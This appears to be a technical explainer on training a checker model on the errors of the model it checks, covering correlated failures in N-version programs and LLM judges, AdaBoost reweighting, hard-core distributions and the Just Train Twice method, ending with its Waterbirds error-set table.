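# Training a checker network on the failures of the model it checks

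## When do a model and its checker fail together?

A checker is a machine-learning model that examines another model's outputs and accepts or flags each one. Developers use checkers where mistakes have serious consequences and people don't have time to look at every output. A checker that errs on the same inputs as the model it checks will accept outputs it should flag. One remedy is to train the checker on that model's failures, either by giving extra weight to the examples the model got wrong or by training the checker to predict the errors directly. Boosting, the best-known related method, trains a series of models, each with more weight on the mistakes of those before it.

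Here f is the checked model and c is the checker. A checker can be a *second solver*, which does the same task as f and raises a flag when their answers differ. For example, a bank could run two different readers on every handwritten cheque and send the cheque to a clerk when the amounts disagree. Conventional software has long used this method. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on separate microprocessors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much.

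A checker can also be an *error predictor*, which estimates whether f's output is wrong without redoing the task. It takes the same input as f, usually along with f's output. For example, an error predictor could take a recording and its automatic transcript and underline the doubtful words.

A *coincident failure* is an input on which f is wrong and c is wrong too. For an error predictor this means that c passes a wrong output. For a second solver on a yes/no task it means that both models give the same wrong answer, so no flag goes up. (With more than two possible answers, two wrong answers can differ and raise a flag by luck.) The *miss rate*, m, is the share of f's errors on which c also fails. A *false alarm* is a correct output of f that c flags. From these definitions,

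P(both wrong) = P(f wrong) × m.

Suppose f and a second solver each get 5% of 10,000 yes/no questions wrong, or 500 errors each. If their errors are statistically independent, c fails on f's errors as often as on other questions, so m is 5% and the two solvers share 25 errors. If m is one half, they share 250, even though each solver is still 95% accurate.

| Miss rate | Shared failures, unflagged | Errors of f caught | False alarms |
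|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 5% (independence) | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 500 |

If the second solver's accuracy stays fixed, each error it stops sharing with f is replaced by an error on a question f got right, which causes a false alarm. This is usually a good trade, since an unflagged error may do much more harm than a false alarm, which requires a second look.

### Why separately built systems share failures

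Two systems built by different people may not fail independently. N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the versions vote, depends on independent failures. To test this assumption in the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program without discussing it among themselves. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

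Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

Single pairs could be far worse than that average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all 323 too, although its overall failure rate was below one in a thousand. As a checker for version 8, it would have missed every failure. Version 24, also from Irvine and also imperfect, shared none of the 323 failures and would have caught them all. The failure rates of versions 20 and 24 would not have shown which was the better checker.

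The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 accepted programs came from five agent tools and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Most of the failures came from one geometry step. The program must find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. Using different programming languages did little to help. Of the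 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that, across 224 programming problems, votes among three or five AI-written programs delivered a little over 40% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, votes delivered less than 30% of that gain.

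### The difficulty function

Programs fail together partly because their developers share textbooks and habits. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that shared failures would appear even without these influences. They considered the population of all programs that developers might write for a task. The fraction of that population that fails on an input x is θ(x), which later writers call the difficulty function. For learned models, the population would be all the networks that a training procedure might produce from different random starts and data samples.

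Now draw two programs from the population, independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs X that arrive in use, this becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the mean difficulty. The actual probability is that square plus the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the variance is zero, and the programs fail independently, if and only if all inputs that can arrive are equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

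Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to produce the 250 shared failures in the example above. Suppose no model fails on 9,000 of the 10,000 questions, and half of all candidate models fail on each of the remaining 1,000. Every model is then wrong about 5% of the time, and two models drawn independently both fail on a quarter of the hard questions, which is 250. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a more extreme example with five possible inputs. The average program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, which corresponds to a miss rate of 64%.

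This looks like bad news for checkers of any kind, since some inputs will always be harder than others. The way out is to stop drawing both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

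Models from two different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose each method has its own set of 1,000 hard questions, and half of its models fail on each question. If the two sets are identical, a model from one method and a model from the other share 250 failures, as before. If the sets overlap in 100 questions, as they would by chance, the models share 25, the number expected under independence. If the sets do not overlap, the models share none, and the covariance is −0.0025, which cancels the product of the two 5% failure rates.

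However, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. The one data set they cite with a negative value came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They also warn that program quality matters as well as diversity. If a second method differs from method A but produces much worse programs, pairing a program from each method can lead to more joint failures than pairing two programs built by method A.

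A developer who trains a checker has an advantage over the software teams of the 1980s, because f already exists. Since f is fixed, its difficulty function is 1 on the inputs it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. With this function in the formula, the expected miss rate is the average of the checker's difficulty function over f's errors. The covariance is negative exactly when this average is lower than the checker's overall error rate. In the running example, the target is a miss rate below 5%. Training on f's failures aims to reach that target by making the checker unusually good on the inputs f gets wrong.

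### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Among language models, an off-the-shelf checker is far from that target. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm. When two Helm models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

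That figure covers only cases where both models have failed, so it is not a miss rate. It matters for a second solver because wrong answers go unflagged when they match. If the 250 shared failures in the worked example had come from four-option questions, 150 of them would go unflagged at 60% agreement.

Kim and colleagues also asked what makes two models err alike. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points, but an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

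Studies of judge models, which are language models that grade other models' outputs, come closer to the checker's situation. Researchers usually report the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they coincide exactly. For two models with the same error rate p, a correlation of ρ gives a miss rate of p + ρ(1 − p).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. With error rates around 32%, this means a second judge would miss nearly 60% of the first judge's errors. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the panel carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

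When Kohli sorted the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Difficulty explains shared failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but a plausible reading of Kohli's result is that difficulty depends on who does the task, so what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for language models.

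Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of chatbot responses in which one was known to be better. The judges picked the better response 91–93% of the time. The mean error correlation among the three was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Either number implies a miss rate of about 0.6, so a developer who checked one of these models with another would catch about 40% of its errors.

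Hossain and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues on whether the provider matters. They found a mean correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from the same one, Google. Among smaller models with downloadable weights, correlation within a model family was lower on one data set and higher on another. The studies may disagree partly because one counts matching wrong answers and the other counts errors on the same items. The comparison of leading judges also covers only six models. Even so, the provider effect on Helm was small, and both studies link higher accuracy with more similar errors, so changing the provider looks like a weak way to reduce shared errors.

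Low error correlation is not enough to make a small judge a useful checker for a leading one. The correlation between their errors was only 0.07, but the small judges were right just 66% of the time, against 89% for the leading ones. A checker that is wrong that often misses many errors even if its own errors are independent. At those error rates, a small judge would miss roughly 43% of a leading judge's errors, compared with about 50% for a second leading judge. It would also raise false alarms on about a third of the leading judge's correct verdicts.

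*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 leading models it examined were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicts about 0.1%. The excess remained when the pool held only one model per provider. For questions like these, it makes no difference which existing model serves as the checker.

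Models with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no text. They gave ordinary language-model judges the items on which each decision model had been most confidently wrong. The judges repeated 96.0% of the wrong answers from one decision model, Jev, and 86.5% of those from the other, Perplexity's Decider. If the errors were independent, these figures would be 50.3% and 47.9%. Some of the errors are debatable, since human raters had often split on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that developers should design future decision models to complement language-model judges, so that each is right where the other is wrong.

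### The general recipe

Training on failures is the most direct way to attempt that. The developer first runs f on labelled examples and collects the ones it gets wrong, the *error set*. Each example i then receives a weight w_i, which is 1 for examples f got right and some larger number λ for those in the error set. (Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost compute the weights by a formula.) Finally the developer trains c to minimise the weighted sum of its losses,

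Σ w_i × loss(c(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is the input and y_i the correct answer. This produces a second solver. For an error predictor, c usually receives f's output along with x_i, and the target y_i becomes a yes/no label for whether f was wrong. The extra weight is then optional, though it helps when errors are rare and c could score well by never raising a flag.

A large λ focuses the checker's training on the error set, but a network with limited capacity and data may then do worse on other inputs, where a second solver's mistakes become false alarms. The error set is also only a sample of f's errors. The miss rate in use is an average over errors that nobody has collected yet, and the recipe lowers it only if those errors resemble the ones in the sample.

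## Why does weighting a model's errors make the next model different?

A developer who gives f's errors extra weight has to decide how much. Boosting supplies a formula, which came from a question in learning theory unrelated to checking. In 1989 Kearns and Valiant asked whether a training procedure that does only slightly better than guessing is as useful, in principle, as one that can reach any accuracy. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it is, and showed how to combine models that are only slightly better than guessing into a highly accurate one.

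### Better than guessing on every weighting

For a yes/no task, a *weak learner* is a training procedure that returns a model with an error rate of at most 1/2 − γ, whatever weights the examples have. Here γ is a fixed positive number that measures the model's minimum advantage over a coin toss. With γ = 0.01, a model that is right 51% of the time is accurate enough.

A weak learner must beat guessing whatever weights the examples are given, which is a strong condition. Schapire and Chen (2003) give an example of a procedure that fails it in the lecture notes *COS 511*. One input turns up a quarter of the time, and the rest come from an enormous set whose labels follow no pattern. A procedure that memorises the common input and guesses on the others has an error of 3/8, well below the 1/2 expected from guessing. No practical amount of data will bring the error much below 3/8, because the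 procedure learns almost nothing about the other inputs. If the common input gets no weight, the procedure loses its advantage over guessing, so it is not a weak learner and boosting can't help it.

Running the same procedure many times and taking a vote doesn't help, since the procedure could return the same model every time. Boosting therefore changes the weights on the training examples between runs. Hsu (2020), in *Boosting*, describes the aim as getting models whose errors are spread out, so that a majority vote is almost always right.

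### The AdaBoost update

The best-known formula for the weights comes from AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. Examples usually start with equal weights that sum to 1. The developer trains f and adds up the weights of the examples it gets wrong to get its error rate ε. AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of every example f got right by ε/(1 − ε), keeps the other weights the same, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

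Before the rescaling, f's errors have a total weight of ε. The examples f got right had a total weight of 1 − ε, and after the multiplication they have (1 − ε) × ε/(1 − ε), which is also ε. The sum is 2ε, so the rescaling divides every weight by 2ε. The net effect is

- weight of an example f got wrong: multiplied by 1/(2ε)
- weight of an example f got right: multiplied by 1/(2(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.05, AdaBoost multiplies each error's weight by 10 and each correct example's weight by about 0.53, a ratio of 19. In the running example, 500 errors at weight 19 have the same total weight as 9,500 correct answers at weight 1. AdaBoost's value for λ, the extra weight on the error set, is (1 − ε)/ε, which would be 99 for a checked model with an error rate of 1%.

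Since the errors now hold exactly half of the total weight, f, which was 95% accurate on the old weights, has an error rate of exactly 1/2 on the new ones. Freund and Schapire point out in a footnote that the update removes the last model's whole advantage. A weak learner has to return a model with an error rate below 1/2, so it cannot return f again.

This is the sense in which reweighting makes the next model different. It doesn't say how different, or where.

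### What the new weights mean for a single checker

Suppose c is a second solver trained on the new weights. It fails on a share m of f's errors, which is the miss rate, and on a share a of the inputs f gets right. Each group holds half of the weight, so the reweighted error of c is

η = (m + a)/2.

Since a cannot be negative, m is at most 2η, and therefore

P(both wrong) = εm ≤ 2ηε.

A low reweighted error guarantees few shared failures, at least for inputs like those that supplied the weights. But the bound does not cover false alarms, which make up a share (1 − ε)a of all inputs. Suppose f fails on 5% of inputs (ε = 0.05), and c fails on 10% of those (m = 0.1) and on 30% of the rest (a = 0.3). The reweighted error is 0.2, so the bound allows shared failures on 2% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.5%, a tenth of f's error rate. However, c also contradicts correct answers from f on 28.5%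 of all inputs. A reviewer would have to go through 3,300 flags in 10,000 questions to find 450 errors.

Ordinary training instead minimises the plain error rate, εm + (1 − ε)a. With ε = 0.05, this is 0.05m + 0.95a, so a change of one percentage point in a affects the error rate as much as a change of 19 points in m. The table compares five possible checkers for the same f.

| Checker | m | a | Plain error | Reweighted error | Shared failures per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 |
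|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of f | 100% | 0% | 5% | 50% | 500 | 0 |
| Second solver that shares half of f's errors | 50% | 2.6% | 5% | 26.3% | 250 | 250 |
| Second solver with independent errors | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25 | 475 |
| The worked case | 10% | 30% | 29% | 20% | 50 | 2,850 |
| Opposite of f | 0% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 0 | 9,500 |

The first three checkers have the same plain error, so a copy of f does as well as a solver with independent errors, and ordinary training doesn't push the checker away from f's mistakes. On reweighted error, the copy ties for last place with a checker that contradicts f on everything.

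But the reweighted error also ranks the worked case above the solver that shares half of f's errors, and many developers would disagree with that ranking. The worked case avoids 200 more shared failures than that solver but raises 2,600 more false alarms, so it is the better checker only if an unflagged error does more than 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. AdaBoost's weights in effect assume a factor of 19, which comes from f's error rate and not from the harm. For a checker, it would make more sense to set λ to the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one unflagged error, because minimising the weighted loss then minimises the expected harm.

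The solver with independent errors does better than the worked case in both columns. Extra weight can move a checker's mistakes from one group of inputs to the other, but it cannot make up for the checker being poor at the task.

### How much data is left

Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in a sample. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals n when all n weights are the same. After the AdaBoost update there are εn errors with weight 1/(2εn) each and (1 − ε)n correct examples with weight 1/(2(1 − ε)n) each. The weights sum to 1, and the squares sum to

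1/(4εn) + 1/(4(1 − ε)n) = 1/(4ε(1 − ε)n).

The effective sample size is therefore 4ε(1 − ε)n. With ε = 0.05 it is 0.19n, so 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 1,900 equally weighted ones. At an error rate of 1% they are equivalent to about 400, and at 0.1%, about 40. A more accurate model therefore leaves less effective data for training its checker, even if the labelled data set stays the same size.

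The weights become more uneven over many rounds. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem*, discuss "smooth" boosting methods, which limit the weight any one example can receive. AdaBoost has no such limit, so a few mislabelled examples can end up with much of the weight.

### A third model to settle disagreements

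Schapire's original construction, five years older than AdaBoost, deals with the false alarms by adding a third model. It has three steps.

1. Train the first model on the original data.
2. Train the second model on a stream of examples in which the first model is right half of the time. To produce each example, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw examples until one turns up that the first model gets right. On tails, draw until one turns up that it gets wrong.
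3. Train the third model only on examples where the first two disagree.

If the first two models agree on an input, the system gives their answer. If they disagree, it gives the third model's answer. This amounts to a majority vote.

The coin toss produces the same half-and-half balance as the AdaBoost update, so the formula η = (m + a)/2 applies to the second model. Suppose each of the three models has an error rate of ε on the examples it trained on, so that m + a = 2ε. The system is wrong when the first two models fail together, which happens on εm of all inputs. It is also wrong when they disagree and the third model picks the wrong side. They disagree on ε(1 − m) + (1 − ε)a of all inputs, and the third model errs on a share ε of those. The total is

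εm + ε[ε(1 − m) + (1 − ε)a].

After substituting a = 2ε − m, every term with m cancels, and what remains is

3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 0.05 this is 0.725%, or about 73 errors in 10,000 questions instead of 500. Because of the cancellation, the total doesn't depend on how the second model's mistakes are divided between questions the first model got wrong and questions it got right. With m = 0.1 and a = 0, the first two models share 50 failures and disagree 450 times, and the third model gets 22.5 of the disagreements wrong, for a total of 72.5 errors. With m = 0 and a = 0.1, they share no failures but disagree 1,450 times, and the third model gets 72.5 of those wrong, which gives the same total.

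The formula 3ε² − 2ε³ is also the error rate of a majority vote among three models that each fail independently with probability ε. Schapire's construction reaches the same rate by choosing the examples that each model trains on, so it does not need the models to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs for that independence and did not find it.

This assumes that the second and third models are as accurate on their own, harder examples as the first was on the original data. If they aren't, the vote can be worse than the first model alone. The checker with m = 0.1 and a = 0.3 disagrees with f on 3,300 questions, and f is right on 2,850 of them, or 86%. If the third model is right on only 80% of those questions, it gets 660 wrong, and with the 50 shared failures the system makes 710 errors, compared with 500 for f. The vote improves on f only if the third model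 is more accurate than f on the questions where f and c disagree.

Schapire then repeated the construction, using three-model votes as the members of a larger vote. If the original models have a 40% error rate, one round reduces it to 35.2%, and six rounds reduce it to about 0.24%. The final system can contain 3⁶, or 729, models.

The construction needs many labelled examples. At an error rate of 5%, the developer has to draw 20 examples on average to find one error, and at 0.1% the average rises to 1,000. To reduce the number needed, Schapire had the first model give deliberately wrong answers at random while the other two were in training. This works for the proof but would be little use for training a checker, because random mistakes don't show where f really fails.

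### What the boosting theorem guarantees

AdaBoost replaces the tree of three-model votes with one long sequence, with a fresh update of the weights after each model. At the end all the models vote, and a model with weighted error ε_t gets a vote of size ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t). Freund and Schapire proved that the error of the vote on the training data is at most the product, over all rounds, of

2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)).

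Each factor is below 1 whenever ε_t is below 1/2. If every model has an advantage of at least γ, the product after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T). When every model is right at least 60% of the time (γ = 0.1), about 230 models are enough to reduce the error to 1%. With γ = 0.01, it takes about 23,000. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, gave a method that combines the fewest possible models, but even that number grows as 1/γ².

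The guarantee depends on the weak learner succeeding in every round. Freund and Schapire expected this to get harder in practice, with error rates rising as the weights moved further from the original data.

With only two models, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. If f has ε = 0.05 and the checker c has η = 0.2, the two factors are 0.44 and 0.8, so the bound on the error of their vote is 35%, although f alone has an error rate of 5%. The vote of f has size ln 19, or 2.9, and that of c has size ln 4, or 1.4, so the combined vote always gives f's answer, and c cannot change it until a third model joins. A checker is useful because of its disagreements with f, which a two-model vote ignores.

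The theorem's assumption is just as weak for a pair of models. An advantage of γ means only that m + a is at most 1 − 2γ. With γ = 0.01, a checker with m = 0.98 and a = 0 meets the requirement, though it differs from f on 10 of 10,000 questions. A checker with m = 0 and a = 0.98 also meets it, though it contradicts nearly everything f gets right. Small advantages like these add up in a vote of thousands of models, but a developer who trains one checker needs a reweighted error far below 1/2, and can find out only by measuring whether training has achieved that.

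### Hard-core distributions

Sometimes no choice of weights will produce a good checker, and the mathematics of boosting shows when. Hsu derives the existence of an accurate vote from von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games. One player chooses weights for the training examples and the other chooses a model from some class. If for every weighting some model in the class beats chance by at least a fixed amount, then one weighted vote of models from the class is right on every training example. So if no weighted vote is right on every example, then on some weighting no model in the class beats chance by that amount.

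That weighting might cover only a handful of awkward examples. Impagliazzo (1995), in *Hard-Core Distributions for Somewhat Hard Problems*, proved that it can cover a substantial share of all inputs. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, state the result for any class of yes/no models, which could be all neural networks of a given design. For a chosen error level δ and a small advantage γ, at least one of these holds:

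- A vote of roughly ln(1/δ)/γ² models from the class, with a suitable threshold, is right on at least 1 − δ of inputs.
- There is a *hard core*, a weighted set that makes up at least 2δ of the inputs, on which no model in the class is right more than 1/2 + γ of the time.

In Impagliazzo's original version, the hard core was a fraction δ of the inputs, and Holenstein later raised this to 2δ. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that 2δ is the best possible, because being wrong half the time on a fraction 2δ of the inputs already produces an overall error of δ.

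Klivans and Servedio (2003) showed in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* that Impagliazzo's proof is essentially a boosting algorithm. Suppose there were no hard core, so that on every large weighted set some model beats chance. The algorithm starts with all inputs at full weight and picks a model that beats chance on them. It then lowers the weight of inputs that the models chosen so far get right by a clear majority, keeps full weight on those where their vote is wrong or tied, and picks another model that beats chance on the new weights. It repeats this until the total weight falls below a fraction δ of its starting value. Every input that the vote still gets wrong has full weight, so the vote must be wrong on less than a fraction δ of inputs. If no vote is that accurate, the algorithm must reach weights on which no model beats chance, and those weights are the hard core.

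If f and every candidate checker belong to one class, and no vote of models from that class gets below a 5% error rate, then about 1,000 of the 10,000 questions form a hard core. Every model in the class is right on only about half of these questions, whatever data it was trained on. This is a stronger condition than in the earlier illustration of Eckhardt and Lee's model, where half of all candidate models failed on each of 1,000 hard questions. Reweighting doesn't remove the hard core, because a checker trained on new weights still belongs to the class.

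On the hard core, f is wrong about half of the time even before any reweighting, so c's error rate there is about (m + a)/2, with m and a measured on the hard core alone. That rate has to be about 1/2, because no model in the class does much better than chance on the hard core, and none does much worse if the class contains the opposite of each model. So m + a is close to 1. A checker that catches 90% of f's errors in the hard core must also contradict about 90% of f's correct answers there, and flagging 90% of these questions at random would do equally well. No checker in the class can be right where f is wrong on these inputs without being wrong about as often where f is right.

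A checker could still flag the whole hard core. In the example, this would catch all 500 of f's errors there and raise 500 false alarms, far fewer than the 2,850 in the worked case. An error predictor could do this directly, while a second solver would have to give a different answer from f on all 1,000 questions. Either way, the checker has to recognise the hard core, and Impagliazzo's result doesn't guarantee that it can.

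Casacuberta and colleagues proved that, for any yes/no task, a rule not much more complex than the models in a given class can divide the inputs into a limited number of regions. Within each region that isn't too small, no model in the class can do much better than chance at distinguishing the correct answers from tosses of one biased coin. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 30% of the inputs in some region. A model in the class can do little better than answer "no" throughout and be wrong 30% of the time, because it can't pick out the exceptions much better than chance. A checker that can compute the regions can flag this one, but it will raise seven false alarms for every three errors it catches.

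Models can fail on the same questions without those questions being a hard core. The 16 questions that all 15 leading language models got wrong show that those 15 models share a weakness. Calling the questions a hard core would be a claim about every model in a class, including models nobody has trained, and a checker trained on such questions might well learn to answer them.

One network's poor performance doesn't prove that a hard core exists. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) explains that a hard core makes a task hard for a class of models, but proving that one exists requires assuming that the task is hard for a larger class, built from many models of the original one. Blanc and colleagues proved that this gap is unavoidable for Boolean circuits, the standard theoretical model of computation. For some tasks, every circuit of size s is wrong on at least 1% of inputs,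 but on every set that makes up a fixed share of the inputs, some circuit of size about γ²s beats chance by γ. With γ = 0.1, that smaller circuit has a size of roughly s/100, ignoring constant factors.

In their simpler example, models must report the majority value among k bits but may read only some of them. A model that reads half the bits is right on less than 80% of inputs. But on any set that makes up a fixed share of the inputs, some single bit predicts the majority slightly better than chance, and its advantage shrinks only as 1/√k. So a developer whose networks all stop improving at 5% error cannot conclude that a checker of the same size would do no better than chance on some large set of inputs. Even where a hard core exists for networks like f, a larger checker, or one with information that f never receives, may still do well on it.

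## What happened when a second network was trained on the first one's errors?

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used the simplest version of the recipe in *Just Train Twice*. They trained a network, collected the training examples it got wrong, copied each one the same number of times (up to 100), and trained a new network of the same design on the enlarged data.

Just Train Twice (JTT) discards the first network and uses the second, which does better on kinds of input that ordinary training neglects. Someone designing a checker would instead keep an ordinary network as f and use the second network as c, a checker that solves the same task itself. JTT's results are therefore evidence about such checkers, though JTT was not intended as a checker and its experiments measured something else.

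### Birds and backgrounds

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built one into the Waterbirds data set, which they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so a network can get 95% of the answers right using only the background.

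In the test images, half of the birds of each kind appear on land and half on water, and a network that relies on the background will call a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. Average accuracy barely reflects such errors because it weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data. Researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies worst. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 72.6% on waterbirds on land.

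### The two stages

JTT first trains an *identification model* in the ordinary way, but for only T epochs, or passes through the data. The training examples this model misclassifies form the error set. A new network then trains on all the data, with the extra weight λ on the error set.

The first network is stopped early because a large network can eventually learn every training example, which would leave the error set empty. A network that has learned the background but not yet the birds makes most of its errors on images where the two disagree. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose T = 60 and λ = 100, and trained the final network for up to 300 epochs. Values of T between 40 and 60 worked well, while lower and higher values did worse. On the other three data sets, T was only one or two epochs.

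### Learning from Failure and two other rivals

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had already used one network's difficulties to train another, but they trained both at the same time. They first examined when a spurious correlation does harm. In one of their data sets, handwritten digits have colours that match the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit was right only 50% of the time once the colours no longer matched, compared with 96% for a network trained without the misleading colours. A network trained to name the colour of the same images was right 99.97% of the time, so the digits did not mislead it. The correlation did harm only when the misleading feature was easier to learn than the real one. In those cases, the network learned the images that fitted the pattern early and the exceptions much later.

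Learning from Failure (LfF) exploits this head start. One network is deliberately biased. If p is the probability it gives to the correct answer, its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where q is a number between 0 and 1. The effect is to multiply each example's usual influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence and one with p = 0.01 keeps 10%, so the network concentrates on what it already gets right. The other network trains on the same examples with the weight

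W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B is the biased network's ordinary loss on the example and L_D is the other network's. If the losses are 2 and 0.5, the weight is 0.8. With 99.5% of the digits in matching colours, this raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

The weights depend on the biased network staying biased. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) points out that this network also trains on the exceptions and gradually learns the real feature from them, so its losses distinguish the exceptions less clearly.

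Liu and colleagues compared JTT with LfF and two other methods. At every step, *CVaR DRO* trains on a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest current loss. (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, and DRO for distributionally robust optimisation.) *Group DRO* requires a group label for every training example and uses the labels to minimise the loss of the worst group directly. Its results show roughly what is possible with full knowledge of the groups.

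### Results on four data sets

Besides Waterbirds, the tests covered CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The CelebA task is to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, and most of the blond people are women. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often appear when the sentences contradict each other. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and comments that mention groups such as Muslims or women are more often labelled toxic. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

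| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

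JTT had the best worst-group accuracy on all four data sets among methods that train without group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments.

The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because the extra weight went almost entirely to the rarer label, toxic comments. Toxic comments appeared in the error set about 8.5 times as often as in the training data, whichever group they mentioned, while non-toxic comments appeared less than a tenth as often. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

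### What the error set contained

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land (recall). These images made up 19.1% of the error set (precision), 16 times their share of the training data. The training data had 4,795 images, so these figures imply an error set of about 260. The table shows the set's estimated make-up, based on the published rates.

| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy of ordinary training | Share of error set |
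|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 99.3% | 1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 96.3% | 52% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 73.3% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 19% |

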